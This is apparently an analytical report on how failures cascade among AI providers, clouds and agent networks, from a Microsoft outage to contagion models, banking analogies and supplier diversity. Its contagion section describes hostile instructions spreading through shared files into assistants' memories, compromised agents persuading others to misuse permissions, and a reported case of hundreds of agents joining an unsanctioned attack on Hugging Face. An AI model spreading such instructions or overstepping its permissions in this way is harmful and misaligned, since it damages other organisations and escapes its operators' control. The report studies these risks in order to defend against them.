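The defect had been in service for about four months without visible harm. Under heavy load, it made competing processes on a server lock up until the machine stopped responding. Stokel-Walker (2026) explains in *Microsoft's outage started with a fix* that this was more likely on newer servers with more processor cores. Microsoft had tested the fix on less powerful hardware.

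Nearly 14 per cent of the gateway's capacity was out of service. The preliminary report attributed this to a separate issue from the day before, but according to the final report it was planned maintenance. If that issue was the day-old bug in Deutscher's account of the November outages, the correction removes one possible sign of a hurried patch that week.

In the proportional model, losing 14 per cent of capacity gives each remaining server 16 per cent more work (1/0.86 = 1.16). Teams traffic and the daily peak added further load. Microsoft maintains that all three together were within normal operating limits and would have caused no disruption without the defect. This is consistent with its statement during the outage, collected in *Microsoft Outage* (Tsai, 2026), that increased traffic was not the cause. The planned headroom was enough for servers that worked as designed, but these servers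 locked up at a lower load. Nobody knew that their true α was therefore smaller than the one in Microsoft's plans.

When servers stopped responding, the traffic system automatically sent their requests to those that still worked, which overloaded them too. At the worst point, more than 80 per cent of the gateway's servers were unresponsive. If all the usual requests had kept arriving, each remaining server would have received more than five times its normal share, which is more than any realistic headroom could cover. A software developer quoted by Stokel-Walker pointed out that automated health checks can't always distinguish a dead server from a slow one, and that removing too many slow ones makes the problem worse. Capping how many servers the checks may remove at once would limit this, but it would leave some users on bad machines.

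The Teams shift was itself a failover. Microsoft runs two separate gateway systems so that a service can move if one has trouble. Teams moved to the gateway it shared with Exchange about 15 hours before the failure, and nothing went wrong until the North American working day. As with the forty backups, a reasonable move for one service used capacity that another would need later.

Recovery was slow partly because, according to EconoTimes, the automated recovery system couldn't restore a gateway with so many unresponsive servers, and some servers failed again when traffic returned to them. The model predicts this second problem. If a fraction g of the servers is back, they can carry at most (1 + α)g of normal demand. With a fifth of them back and 25 per cent headroom, they can carry a quarter of normal demand, before counting any retries or backlog. Microsoft therefore isolated a portion of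 the servers, restarted them, and let traffic return in stages. Engineers also had no recent change to undo, so they had to find the defect and revert that part of the code during the outage. Tony Redmond, who writes about Microsoft 365, saw email arrive again after nearly 18 hours, about six hours before the official end of the outage (Redmond, 2026, *The Great Exchange Online Outage of November 2026*).

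The outage looks partly metastable. It continued through the North American night, long after peak traffic had passed, and the returning servers kept failing. But the defect also remained until engineers removed it, so the trigger had not fully gone. Separating the two effects would require hourly data on the gateway's load and the number of working servers.

Retries also helped save delayed mail. Mail servers that can't deliver a message keep it and try again at long intervals, which adds less load than retrying every few seconds. As the backlog grew, Microsoft extended the retry period from 24 to 48 hours so that delayed messages would not go back to their senders, according to Jornal 24 Horas' *Apagão da Microsoft* (2026). Slashdot relays that all queued business email eventually arrived, but some messages to consumer mailboxes that had been inactive for more than 30 days bounced.

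A possible precedent is another Microsoft 365 outage, which lasted more than nine hours on 22 January 2026. CRN's *Microsoft 365 Nine-Hour-Plus Outage* (2026) reports lingering imbalances during the recovery. One explanation, quoted in Slashdot's *Microsoft 365 Endured 9+ Hours of Outages Thursday* (2026), is that the backup system became overloaded while the main one was down for maintenance. The speaker said only that this seemed to have happened. If so, it is the simplest case of the threshold, because maintenance removed a large f and the backup lacked the headroom for the load.

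The proportional model accounts well for the spread of the November outage and for the failures on restart. It cannot represent capacity that shrinks as load rises, which is what the defect caused. It also doesn't explain the timing, because it treats load as constant, while the real load built up over a working day. Finally, it assumes that all work can move equally easily. Teams, OneDrive and SharePoint were among the services that could move traffic off the failing gateway, but Exchange Online couldn't do so on the same scale. That left its users without email, but it may also have prevented the second gateway from receiving more load than it could carry.

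Microsoft ruled out AI agents as a cause, but agents were among the software affected. The outage reached Microsoft 365 Copilot, the company's AI assistant. According to 365Fanatic, the interfaces that other programs use to read and send email also failed. An agent that used them to handle customers' messages would have stopped even if its model provider was working, and switching to another model would not have helped. An agent that retried after errors would have added requests to a gateway that was already failing.

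## Faults that pass from one agent to another

Overload spreads as work moves between services. Other faults spread through content, when one agent reads a wrong answer, a corrupted record or a hostile instruction that another agent produced.

Suppose the refund agent misreads a complaint and records a whole line of lamps as a fire hazard. The retailer's purchasing agent reads the record and cancels its next order, giving the hazard as the reason. The manufacturer's agent reads the cancellation and warns twenty other shops, whose agents take the lamps off sale. Every model, cloud and tool server works normally. This is a cascade in the strict sense, because the shops' agents would not have made a mistake without the refund agent's error.

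Protections against outages don't stop a false record from spreading between agents. No call fails, so no program retries or fails over, and a backup model from another provider would read the same false record. A service works again once engineers fix it, but a false record stays in every database and message that repeats it until someone finds each copy. However, content spreads only as fast as agents read it, and any reader can check a claim and reject it.

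### When one bad source is enough

The simplest model is a branching process, in which each fault directly causes an average of λ others, where λ is the propagation rate. If λ is below 1, the generations add up to 1 + λ + λ² + … = 1/(1 − λ), the same expression as in the overload model. At λ = 0.8, one fault leads to an average total of five, including itself. If the number of faults that each one directly causes follows a Poisson distribution, 45 per cent of faults at λ = 0.8 cause no others, but the standard deviation of the total is 10, twice the mean.

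When λ is above 1, a fault may spread without limit or die out by itself. At λ = 1.5, about 42 per cent of faults die out, and two in a row do so about one time in six. A company that has seen a couple of faults die out therefore can't conclude that its λ is below 1.

For agents, λ is the number of agents that read a faulty output, multiplied by the chance that a reader accepts and repeats the fault. If an agent's reports go to eight others, and each repeats a false claim one time in ten, λ is 0.8. With twelve readers, λ is 1.2.

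### When several neighbours have to agree

A branching process assumes that one bad source can be enough to pass on a fault, whereas in Duncan Watts's 2002 threshold model, whether a node switches depends on all its neighbours. *Cascades on a class of clustered random networks* (2010) sets out a version in which a node switches permanently once the fraction of its neighbours that have switched exceeds its threshold.

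According to *Epidemic processes in complex networks* (2014), large cascades can occur in a network with an average of k links per node when the fraction of bad neighbours needed to make a node fail is below 1/k, so that one bad neighbour is enough for a typical node. A fault that passes between nodes like an infection spreads widely when its chance of crossing a link is above 1/k.

The two models therefore predict opposite effects from adding links. Suppose each agent goes from four neighbours to ten. If a fault has a 15 per cent chance of crossing each link, λ rises from about 0.6 to about 1.5, so the extra links let the fault spread. If an agent instead fails only when more than 15 per cent of its neighbours have failed, one failed neighbour out of four is enough but one out of ten isn't, so the extra links stop the fault.

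Language-model agents don't exactly follow a rule based on either a fixed fraction or a fixed number of contacts. Baumann and Starnini (2026), in *Predictability of Collective Behavior in Networks of LLM Agents*, ran 1,000 agents on a small open model, Mistral 7B. Each agent decided whether to share a political post after seeing how many of its contacts had shared it. Agents almost never shared when 2 of 10 contacts had, but when 20 of 100 had, they shared between 20 and 94 per cent of the time, depending on the post. This rules out a fixed fraction. The number needed was not fixed either, since an agent with 20 contacts needed about 6 or 7 sharers before it was more likely than not to share, while one with 152 contacts needed about 12 to 18.

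The content mattered most when agents had few contacts. When one of an agent's three contacts had shared a post, the agent passed it on 82 per cent of the time if it was about gun rights, but at most 23 per cent of the time if it was one of the other three posts. On a sparse network, the gun-rights post's reach jumped from under 2 per cent of agents to about 73 per cent, while the reach of the others grew gradually with the number of initial sharers.

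Baumann and Starnini could predict most of these cascades closely from tests on single agents, provided they measured the response separately for each number of contacts. This is encouraging for calibrating models, because single-agent tests take few resources. But these agents had no memory and were told to maximise engagement, so the numbers don't apply to agents that handle refunds or purchase orders.

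An agent's instructions can even determine which model of contagion applies. In *Coherence-Driven Belief Formation and Population Dynamics of Contagion in LLM Agents*, Banerjee and Moghaddas (2026) told agents how many of ten peers had accepted a claim about the next day's temperature in Boston. Agents with a credulous persona accepted the claim once one peer had, as in a branching process, while agents with a sceptical persona never accepted it. Agents between these extremes behaved as if they had a threshold that depended on the source. They accepted a plausible claim once three expert peers had, but required more than nine peers if those peers were unreliable.

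The researchers then placed 30 agents on networks with equal numbers of links. In borderline cases, the claim reached an average of 67 per cent of agents when an agent's neighbours were also neighbours of one another, and 43 per cent when the links were close to random. A branching process predicts the opposite, because in a tight group a fault is often passed to agents that already have it. Once the whole group believed the claim, the other agents kept believing it even after the researchers removed the fixed-belief agents that had established it. Correcting the original source may therefore not be enough. Both models in these tests were small, and larger ones may defer less to their peers.

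Some evidence suggests that language models can act independently of the crowd. Nagaraj and Lee describe a 2025 trading experiment by Hansen and Lee in which models followed the crowd against their own information in 0 to 9 per cent of decisions, compared with about 20 per cent for finance professionals. The models did so more often when they were instructed to maximise profit and following the crowd was profitable.

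### A contagion threshold for a fleet

Nagaraj and Lee apply the branching account to a fleet of agents built on one foundation model. If each agent has c links on average, and a compromise crosses each link with probability q, then λ = cq. Below 1, an outbreak stays at a handful of agents however large the fleet is. Above 1, an outbreak that takes off reaches a share S of the fleet, where

S = 1 − e^(−λS)

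This equation is another form of the one for a single percolating network, and S again grows from zero without a jump. S is 31 per cent at λ = 1.2 and 80 per cent at λ = 2. It is also the chance that a fault starting at a random agent grows into a large cascade.

Segmentation limits how far a fault can spread. If the operator of a fleet with λ = 2 divides it into four unlinked groups, one fault can reach at most about 20 per cent of the fleet, and with sixteen groups about 5 per cent. A fault still spreads to most of the group it starts in. Using a variety of models limits the spread by lowering q, because an exploit written for one model may fail on another.

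Neither measure removes the agents' shared exposure, which sets a minimum level of risk for the fleet. If sixteen groups are sealed off from each other but run on the same model, a bad update to that model still reaches all of them.

Segmentation also has two weaknesses. An attacker who starts an outbreak in every group at once can still reach the full 80 per cent of the fleet. Also, operators usually segment credentials and tools but may leave agents able to message each other across groups. A compromised agent can then persuade another to use its legitimate permissions for a harmful action. Nagaraj and Lee show that the λ values of the two routes add. If λ is 0.8 through shared tools and 0.4 through persuasion, neither route alone can sustain a large outbreak, but the combined λ is 1.2 and an outbreak can reach 31 per cent of the fleet.

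Adding the two rates assumes that a persuaded agent can also pass on the technical compromise. If it can pass on only the message, large outbreaks require one of the rates to exceed 1 by itself. The parameters are illustrative, as they were for the floor.

### Spread measured in groups of agents

The most direct measurement of λ comes from Niu, Shu and Zhao (2026), in *Reliability-Contagion Feasibility in LLM Multi-Agent Networks*. They connected six copies of Grok 4.3, gave one of them a false claim about a fictional task, and counted how many neighbours adopted it.

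| Links per agent | Errors caused directly by the first (36 tasks) | Share of the other five agents that adopted the error (12 tasks) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.67 | 20% |
| 4 | 1.33 | 33% |
| 5 | 1.67 | 33% |

A neighbour accepted the claim a third of the time in all three networks, so λ grew in proportion to the number of links. At four links λ was above 1, but the error reached only a third of the other agents, because in a group of six there are soon no new agents for it to reach.

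Because the agents were copies of one model, an acceptance rate of exactly a third in each network could also arise if they all accepted the claim on some tasks and all rejected it on others. If so, the average of 1.67 would be a mixture of fives and zeros, and real cascades among identical agents would be closer to all or nothing than a branching process predicts.

Cutting links also makes it harder for agents to correct each other. Niu and colleagues calculate an example with 32 agents, each independently right 65 per cent of the time. Each agent needs at least 16 neighbours to reach 90 per cent accuracy by majority vote. With 16 neighbours, if agents accept a third of the false claims they receive, λ is 0.64 and errors die out. If they accept two thirds, λ is 1.28, and no network can both reach 90 per cent accuracy and make errors die out. Assuming independence overstates the accuracy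 of the vote, since copies of one model tend to share their mistakes.

Errors spread much further in tests by Xie, Zhu and colleagues (*From Spark to Fire*, 2026). They built teams of agents with six widely used frameworks and placed an outdated notice about a change of data source in the first agent's standing instructions. In five of the six frameworks, every agent ended up relying on the notice, even in some teams with a reviewer. The notice spread one agent at a time in teams that worked in a chain, but in teams directed by a coordinator, it spread to all the other agents once the coordinator had it. In two frameworks with a coordinator, a fault that began with the coordinator reached every agent, while one that began with a worker reached 10 to 16 per cent of them.

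The higher spread is probably due largely to the notice's place in the agents' instructions, which agents treat as authoritative. When Xie and colleagues inserted false claims as ordinary messages, the share of wrong final results stayed below 12 per cent in all but one setting. When they made the same kind of claim look official or urgent, the share exceeded 75 per cent in five of the six frameworks. A λ measured with one kind of message is therefore of little use for predicting how another kind will spread.

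They also tested a filter that splits each message into single claims, checks them against what it has already confirmed and sends false ones back. It kept the final result clean in 89 to 94 per cent of attacked runs, compared with 32 per cent when agents only reviewed their own work. Depending on how strictly the filter checked, each safe result took 1.7 to 4.5 times as many tokens as with self-review. Blocking false claims was essential, since a version that flagged them but let them through protected only 3 per cent of runs in a separate test.

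Position matters in much larger groups too. *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations* (Passaro, Flint and colleagues, 2026) simulated 10,000 agents whose behaviour was extracted from four language models. Once the agents had settled on one of two words, the researchers added stubborn agents that always used the other. On the network with the most unevenly distributed connections, the share of stubborn agents needed to overturn the choice was 3 per cent if they held the best-connected positions, 16 per cent if they were placed at random and 35 per cent if they held the least-connected positions. A choice of word is not a fault, but the ordering matches the results for the star-shaped teams and those of *Emergence of Preferential Attachment and Glass-Ceiling Effects in Autonomous Networks of LLMs* (2026), which found that false content from central agents spread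 faster and further, while content from peripheral agents often stayed contained.

### Whether such faults cross company boundaries

The lamp example assumes that the manufacturer's agent believes the retailer's agent. In the experiments so far, the agents worked in one group under one researcher's instructions. A business has more reason to distrust a message from outside, and a person may read it first.

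*Share-Borne AI Virus* (2026) comes closest to testing a real boundary between agents. It simulated personal assistants with separate users and private memories. The assistants couldn't contact each other, but their users exchanged files. Three of the 30 assistants received files containing a hostile instruction, and the study tracked whether it passed into an assistant's memory, from there into a new file, and on to the next reader. The instruction reached 60 to 80 per cent of assistants running GPT-5.6 Luna, and 90 to 100 per cent with two open models. Early in a run, each affected assistant passed it to an average of 1.3 to 2.1 others.

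The number of infections passed on varied widely around that average. More than half of the affected assistants infected no others, while in one run a single widely read file accounted for 22 of the 30 infections. The number of affected assistants also grew at a roughly steady rate, by about one every two time steps, because assistants didn't open affected files very often. An outbreak like this would give people more time to react than λ alone suggests.

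Separate memories are only part of the boundary between companies. All the assistants in a run used the same model and the same software, which by default saved memories without screening them and allowed connections to outside services. The main version of the attack needed such a connection, so a company that blocks unfamiliar destinations would stop it. The researchers also tuned the attack to each model, which took about 4,000 trial jobs for GPT-5.6 Luna, whereas accidental errors aren't tuned to spread. The results show that private memory alone doesn't contain a well-designed attack, but they don't give a value of λ for ordinary mistakes that spread between firms.

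Real incidents provide only partial evidence that faults pass between agents. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, found in August 2026 that about 700 of some 1,200 OpenAI agents had joined an unsanctioned attack on the AI platform Hugging Face, which is evidence that similar agents can go wrong together. The attack crossed a company boundary as a break-in, so it does not show a fault passing from one company's agent to another's. *Share-Borne AI Virus* cites a count of 506 posts with hostile instructions for AI readers that appeared within 72 hours on Moltbook, a social network for agents. The count shows that such content circulates outside laboratories, but not how many agents obeyed it or passed it on.

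Anthropic's faulty answers in 2025 and the poisoned versions of LiteLLM put bad content into many organisations, but in each case it came from a shared supplier, so these are common-cause failures. To show that a fault spread from one organisation to another, investigators would need records from both showing that the second one's agent acted on the first one's output. There is also little history to draw on, since Hammond and colleagues still described groups of advanced agents as relatively rare in 2025.

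Even a small leak between companies can matter. Suppose each faulty agent causes λ₁ further faults inside its own company and λ₂ in other companies. A fault that enters a company leads to 1/(1 − λ₁) faults there, so that company passes on

λ₂/(1 − λ₁)

faults to others. With λ₁ = 0.8 and λ₂ = 0.1, the result is 0.5, and an outbreak reaches two companies on average before it dies out. If λ₁ rises to 0.9, the result is 1, the point at which an outbreak may continue indefinitely, although no more faults cross the boundary per agent than before. (This assumes large companies, and that each fault that crosses reaches a new one.) A company could estimate λ₁ by planting harmless false records among its own agents and tracing them. To estimate λ₂, it would need its customers and suppliers to trace them too.

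## Network shapes that carry failures between organisations

A failure can spread from one organisation to others by several routes. Other organisations may depend on the same supplier, displaced work may overload a service they use, or their agents may act on a faulty message. Organisations and suppliers that depend on each other can also cause each other to fail. The shape of the network determines how many organisations each route reaches, and a shape that blocks one route can open another.

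### Hubs

A hub is a node with far more links than most. In percolation models, a single network with hubs survives random node losses unusually well. If the node at the end of a random link has b other links on average, the network keeps a giant component as long as more than 1/b of its nodes survive. A random link is more likely to lead to a given hub than to a given node with few links, so hubs raise b and lower this threshold even if the average number of links stays the same.

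Suppose 10 per cent of nodes are hubs with 22 links each and the rest have two, for an average of four. The hubs hold 55 per cent of all link ends, so following a random link leads to a node with an average of b = 0.55 × 21 + 0.45 × 1 = 12 other links. A giant component needs b above 1, so random losses break up this network only when about 8 per cent of its nodes are left. Losing just the hubs also breaks it up, because the remaining nodes lose 55 per cent of their links on average and b drops to 0.45.

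Coupling two networks turns the advantage against random faults into a disadvantage. The right-hand column below uses the model of Buldyrev and colleagues, in which every node depends on one randomly chosen node in the other network.

| Links per node (average of four) | One network collapses when this share of nodes is left | Coupled pair collapses at |
|---|---|---|
| Exactly four each | 33% | 59% |
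| Placed at random | 25% | 61% |
| 22 for a tenth of nodes, two for the rest | 8% | 71% |

A hub's partner is usually a node with few links, which easily loses contact with its own network and causes the hub to fail too. A network with hubs also has more of these small nodes than an evenly linked network with the same average number of links. The textbook *The Atlas for the Aspiring Network Scientist* (2021) notes that the outcome depends on how the numbers of links of partner nodes in the two layers are correlated. *Cascading Failures in Interdependent Systems* (La, 2017) found the opposite effect, that more variation in the number of links makes widespread failure less likely. La studied cascades that begin with one or a few random failures, whereas Buldyrev and colleagues remove a large share of the nodes at once.

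Most agents need their suppliers, but the suppliers don't need them, so the single network is the closer comparison. If a random small tool company failed, it would rarely matter much, but the failure of a large provider or cloud would. However, faults don't strike suppliers at random. Attackers choose their targets, and a hub's failure also displaces the most work. In simulations by Passaro and colleagues, well-connected agents also had the most influence.

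Gai, Haldane and Kapadia compared bank networks with hubs to evenly linked ones in *Complexity, Concentration and Contagion*. They simulated 250 banks, in which a bank that ran short of cash withdrew its loans to other banks and could leave them short too. When a random bank got into trouble and banks had few links on average, contagion was rarer and milder in the network with hubs. But contagion in that network became almost certain, over a wide range of average link counts, when the trouble started at the bank with the most lending relationships. In the evenly linked network, it made little difference which bank got into trouble first.

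### Bridges between clusters

A cluster, or module, is a group of nodes with many links to each other and few to the rest of the network. A bridge is a link between clusters, and its effect depends on what it carries.

Some bridges give nodes another route to the rest of the network. Hu and colleagues show that if two random networks depend on each other completely, such bridges have the same effect as extra links inside each network. With four internal links per node, adding one bridge per node lowers the share of nodes that must survive the initial failure to prevent collapse from 61 to 49 per cent. Bridges that create new dependencies make the networks more fragile.

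Bridges that carry load can be useful up to a point. Brummitt, D'Souza and Leicht (2011), in *Suppressing cascades of load in interdependent networks*, used the sandpile model, a standard model of cascades:

1. Grains of load fall on random nodes.
2. A node's capacity equals its number of links. When it has too many grains, it topples and sends one to each neighbour.
3. Neighbours may then topple too. A small share of the grains disappears along the way, so the load doesn't build up for ever.

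One study joined two networks of 2,000 nodes, each node with three internal links, and varied the share of nodes that also had a link to the other network. Raising that share from 0.1 per cent to about 7.5 per cent cut the chance of a cascade through more than half of one network by about 70 per cent, because the other network absorbed some of the load. Raising it further increased the chance again, because load returned more easily and cascades that began in the other network crossed over.

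The number of bridges that was best for one network was worse for the pair. The largest cascades across both networks grew as bridges were added, mostly because every new link also added capacity and therefore load. Rewiring existing links into bridges instead did not significantly increase the largest cascades. The best number of bridges also differed between networks of different capacity. When nodes had three internal links in one network and four in the other, the best share was about 5 per cent for the weaker network and 30 per cent for the stronger one.

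These percentages don't apply to backup contracts, which move work without adding capacity, but the running example of 100 organisations also has an optimal number of backups. Suppose provider A fails, headroom is 25 per cent, and some of A's 40 customers have backups spread across B, C and D in proportion to those providers' size. As the number of customers with backups rises from 0 to 15, the number of organisations that stop falls from 40 to 25. A sixteenth customer with a backup overloads the remaining providers, and if overloaded providers collapse, all 100 organisations stop.

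### Wiring inside a cluster

*Resiliency and Robustness of Complex, Multi-Genre Networks* (2016) compares cliques, in which every member links to every other, with trees, in which a node's neighbours have no links to each other. If one failed neighbour is enough to make a node fail, cliques are safer because the failure can't spread beyond the clique, which has only five members when each node has four links. If a node's risk rises with the number of its failed neighbours, trees are safer because a node's neighbours don't directly raise each other's risk.

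*Network Effects on Robustness of Dynamic Systems* (2019) explains the second case with a failure that can "ricochet". To apply this to agents, suppose that one agent believes a claim only if it hears it from two neighbours. One neighbour makes an error, and the other repeats whatever it hears. If the two neighbours are linked, the agent hears the error twice and accepts it; otherwise, it hears the error once and rejects it. The paper proves that when every node has two links, the safest network is either a set of triangles or an endless chain, depending on how many failed neighbours the nodes can withstand.

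Tests of clustering can mislead if they also change another property of the network. *Influence of Clustering on Cascading Failures in Interdependent Systems* (2017) reports that an earlier study traced an apparent harm from clustering to the method used to generate the clustered networks, which also made nodes with similar numbers of links more likely to be neighbours. Among networks where this tendency was similar, clustering made cascades smaller and harder to start.

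### Long supply chains and loops

A longer supply chain gives two organisations more chances to share a supplier. Suppose there are four layers, each with a Herfindahl index of 0.30, and that an organisation's choice in one layer doesn't affect its choice in another. Two random organisations then have a 30 per cent chance of sharing a supplier in any given layer, and a 76 per cent chance of sharing one in at least one layer (1 − 0.7⁴). In about three pairs in four, a single fault at a shared supplier could therefore cause both organisations to fail.

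A longer chain of agents also makes overload worse if every layer retries failed requests, but it can make a false claim less likely to spread if each agent checks what it receives. At the one-in-three acceptance rate that Niu and colleagues measured, a claim would survive three steps about 4 per cent of the time. This estimate assumes that the checks are independent, but checks by similar agents may be less so. *Position* (2026), a paper on the safety of groups of agents, reports that when language models deliberate in sequence, early judgments spread whether or not they are correct, and that changing the order of the agents can greatly change the result. These effects appeared across model families and sizes, so using larger models may not remove them.

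Loops of mutual dependence between organisations make sudden collapse and difficult restarts possible. In an overload, a loop can return work to the service that shed it. A loop can also return a false claim to the agent that first made it, which may then mistake it for independent confirmation. Loops do not change how many organisations a common cause stops directly.

### The length of dependency links

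Many dependencies are local, such as a data centre's need for a nearby power station. *Cascading Failures in Interdependent Lattice Networks* (Li, Bashan and colleagues, 2012) models such dependencies with two square grids placed on the same map. Each node has four neighbours in its own grid and one partner in the other grid, and the two partners need each other. Partners are at most r grid steps apart along each axis.

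| Maximum distance r | Pair collapses when this share of nodes is left | Type of collapse |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 59.3% | Gradual |
| About 8 | 73.8% | Changes from gradual to abrupt |
| Unlimited | 68.3% | Abrupt |

At r = 0, each node's partner is at the same point on the map, and the two grids behave like one. For small r, failures pass back and forth between them but stay local, and the pair shrinks gradually.

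Medium-length dependencies are the most dangerous in this model. When partners can be up to about r = 8 apart, a random gap can be large enough to start spreading. Nodes near its edge lose partners inside it, which cuts off more nodes and widens the gap until the whole system is gone. When partners can be much further apart, the damage is spread more thinly, so a larger initial fault is needed to bring the system down.

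Gross and colleagues describe a related danger from local damage. For some combinations of damage and distance, the grids withstand scattered faults, but a hole above a critical size spreads through the whole network. That critical size doesn't depend on how large the network is, so enlarging the network doesn't make it safer.

Both results require that dependencies run in both directions and that nodes link only to their neighbours. These conditions may hold for power stations and the local computers that control them, but they fit contracts for AI models poorly. A retailer in Leeds can use a provider in Virginia as easily as one in London, and the provider doesn't depend on the retailer.

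Giving two layers the same links makes their collapse gradual in percolation models. But when overload causes the failures, links shared between layers can make the whole system less robust to a deliberate attack, as Zhou and Elmokashfi (2017) found in *Overload-based cascades on multiplex networks and effects of inter-similarity*.

### What models of banking add

Economists have long studied a similar trade-off in bank lending. A bank that lends to many others loses little when one of them fails, but it is exposed to more possible failures.

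Gai and Kapadia (2008), in *Contagion in Financial Networks*, simulated 1,000 banks with random links. Each bank lends 20 per cent of its assets to other banks, split evenly among its borrowers, and has a capital buffer of 4 per cent of its assets. If a borrower fails, the bank loses the whole loan. A bank with four borrowers fails when one of them does, because it loses 5 per cent of its assets. A bank with eight borrowers loses 2.5 per cent with each failure, so it survives the first but fails after the second.

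In a simulation of 1,000 bank networks at each level of connectivity, one random bank in each network lost all its outside assets. Contagion was defined as the failure of more than 5 per cent of banks. It was most likely, at about 80 per cent, when banks had three or four borrowers on average. When the average was above eight, contagion occurred in at most five of the 1,000 networks, but every bank failed when it did. Most banks in these highly connected networks can survive one loss, but if the first failure happens to hit a group of weaker banks, many others suffer several losses at once.

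Gai and Kapadia called such systems "robust-yet-fragile", and in the final working paper, *Contagion in financial networks* (2010), they argued that the financial system's resilience to fairly large shocks before 2007 was not a reliable guide to its future. Similarly, if a densely linked system of agents has absorbed dozens of outages, that is good evidence that most outages are harmless, but weak evidence about the size of the worst one.

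Acemoglu, Ozdaglar and Tahbaz-Salehi (2015), in *Systemic Risk and Stability in Financial Networks*, proved that the best network depends on the size of the shock. They assumed n banks that each owe other banks the same large total. Each bank must first pay outside creditors, such as depositors, an amount v, and it earns a, which leaves a − v to spare. One bank then suffers a loss ε, and banks recover nothing by selling unfinished projects. The critical shock is

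ε* = n(a − v)

which is the spare money in the whole system. Below it, the safest network is one in which every bank owes equal amounts to all the others, and only the bank that was hit fails. The most dangerous is a ring, where each bank owes everything to a single neighbour. Above ε*, the fully linked network is as bad as the ring and every bank fails, while groups with very weak links between them do better.

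With 20 banks that each have £1 million to spare, ε* is £20 million. The table compares one fully linked network with two separate, fully linked groups of ten.

| Loss at one bank | Banks that fail if all 20 are linked | Banks that fail in two groups of ten |
|---|---|---|
| £5 million | 1 | 1 |
| £15 million | 1 | 10 |
| £25 million | 20 | 10 |

Separation helps against the largest shock because outside creditors of the bank that was hit absorb part of the loss, which would otherwise pass to other banks. Acemoglu and colleagues also show that common measures of centrality can fail to identify the most dangerous bank. For large shocks, they propose a "harmonic distance", which is the average number of steps a random walk takes to get from a given bank to the bank that was hit. Each step moves from a bank to one of its debtors, with a probability proportional to the debt. Banks within a critical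 distance fail, so the most dangerous bank is the one closest to all the others.

In a different model, by Elliott, Golub and Jackson, banks own shares in each other. *Sensitivity and Computational Complexity in Financial Networks* (2015) explains that neither larger holdings nor more partners consistently makes that system safer or more dangerous. *Systemic Risk in Financial Networks* (2020), a survey, adds that correlated investments can cancel the benefit of having many partners. In its example, ten partners are enough to stop a cascade if the banks' investments are unrelated, but a second bank fails if the investments are correlated. The equivalent for agents would be ten suppliers that all run on one cloud.

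### Four layouts for one hundred organisations

The running example can show how much the layout matters when the number of organisations stays the same.

- **One hub:** all 100 organisations use one provider on one cloud.
- **Separate clusters:** providers A and C serve 60 organisations from cloud X, while B and D serve 40 from cloud Y. Nobody has a backup.
- **Clusters with a shared tool:** the same, except that all 100 also need one tool server, which runs on Y.
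- **Full cross-connection:** every organisation can use all four providers, and work moves automatically to the survivors in proportion to their size.

Each provider stops for one day a year and each cloud for one day every ten years. Headroom is 25 per cent, and an overloaded provider collapses for the day unless otherwise noted in the table. An overload begins when one provider, picked at random with equal probability, receives extra requests equal to the normal work of 15 or 30 organisations.

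The first two results columns show the expected loss in organisation-days and, in brackets, the most organisations stopped on any one day. The last two show the average number of organisations that a surge stops and, in brackets, the worst case.

| Layout | Provider failures, per year | Cloud failures, per ten years | Surge of 15 | Surge of 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One hub | 100 (100) | 100 (100) | 0 (0) | 100 (100) |
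| Separate clusters | 100 (40) | 100 (60) | 25 (40) | 25 (40) |
| Clusters with a shared tool | 100 (40) | 160 (100) | 25 (40) | 25 (40) |
| Full cross-connection | 200 (100) | 200 (100) | 0 (0) | 100 (100) |
| Full cross-connection, excess work refused | 37.5 (25) | 75 (50) | 0 (0) | 4 (4) |

The hub and the separate clusters have the same expected loss from outages, because four smaller providers together fail four times as often as one large provider, but each outage causes a quarter of the loss. Separation reduces only the worst-case loss. If the single provider used its size to halve its failure rate, the hub would have the lower expected loss, but an outage would still stop every organisation.

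The shared tool undoes much of the benefit of separation, since a failure of cloud Y now stops all 100 organisations. The table leaves out faults in the tool itself. If the tool also stops for one day a year, the annual loss rises by another 100 organisation-days.

Full cross-connection follows the pattern Acemoglu and colleagues found. The four providers' combined headroom equals the work of 25 organisations, so they absorb a surge of 15 and collapse under one of 30. They also collapse whenever A or B fails, because the remaining providers can't carry the extra work. The result depends on headroom. At 5 per cent headroom, any provider failure stops everyone and the annual loss is 400 organisation-days. Between 43 and 67 per cent, only A's failure stops everyone and the loss is 100, as with separate clusters. Above 67 per cent, provider failures cause no loss.

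When providers refuse excess work, the ranking changes, and the cross-connected layout does at least as well as every other row in every column. Separate clusters would also benefit from refusing work, but in a surge of 30 they would still lose about 10 organisations' worth of work on average, compared with 4 for the cross-connected layout. Refusal has the same effect as the outside creditors in the banking model, because some of the loss leaves the network instead of moving to the next provider. This assumes that refused agents wait instead of retrying at once.

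### Conclusions that hold and conclusions that reverse

In any kind of failure, organisations that depend on a stopped supplier and have no working alternative stop too. Overload or contagion can only add to their number. Complete separation protects organisations from any kind of failure on the other side, but it has to cover tools, identity services and messages as well as models and clouds, because one part that everyone needs is enough to undo it.

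Other conclusions depend on how the failure spreads.

| Feature | Helps when | Hurts when |
|---|---|---|
| More links between organisations | Spare capacity exceeds the shock, or agents can outvote one bad source | The shock exceeds spare capacity, or one bad source is enough |
| A few large hubs | Random faults strike a single network | A hub fails, or random faults strike two networks that need each other |
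| Neighbours linked to each other | One bad source is enough to spread a fault | Several sources have to agree |
| Two layers with the same wiring | The layers depend on each other | An attack causes overload |

The measured network resembles clusters with shared parts more than it resembles the other three layouts. A few providers serve most customers, but they rent from some of the same clouds. The Claude and Grok outages of September 2026 probably came from one of these shared parts.

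The clusters are therefore fairly certain to be connected, but it is much less certain how close the network is to full cross-connection. Many businesses pay both Anthropic and OpenAI, but no published figures show how many could move their work from one to the other. If many of them have set up automatic failover, a large outage would look more like one of the last two rows of the layout table, depending on whether the surviving provider refuses the excess work or fails under it.

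## What diversity of suppliers would buy

Supplier diversity is the degree to which the suppliers in use fail at different times and for different reasons. Diversity between organisations, where a retailer and its competitors each use only one provider but not the same one, spreads losses out over time. Diversity inside an organisation, where the retailer has a second provider to switch to, reduces losses.

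### Different suppliers for different organisations

Suppose that each provider is down 1 per cent of the time, independently of the others, and leave the clouds aside for now. As in the comparison of one hub with separate clusters, the average loss is the same whether all 100 organisations in the running example use one provider or split 40, 30, 20 and 10 among four. Only the pattern changes:

| | One provider | Four providers |
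|---|---|---|
| Average number of organisations down | 1 | 1 |
| Share of time that any are down | 1% | 3.9% |
| Share of time that half or more are down | 1% | 0.04% |
| Share of time that all are down | 1% | 0.000001% |

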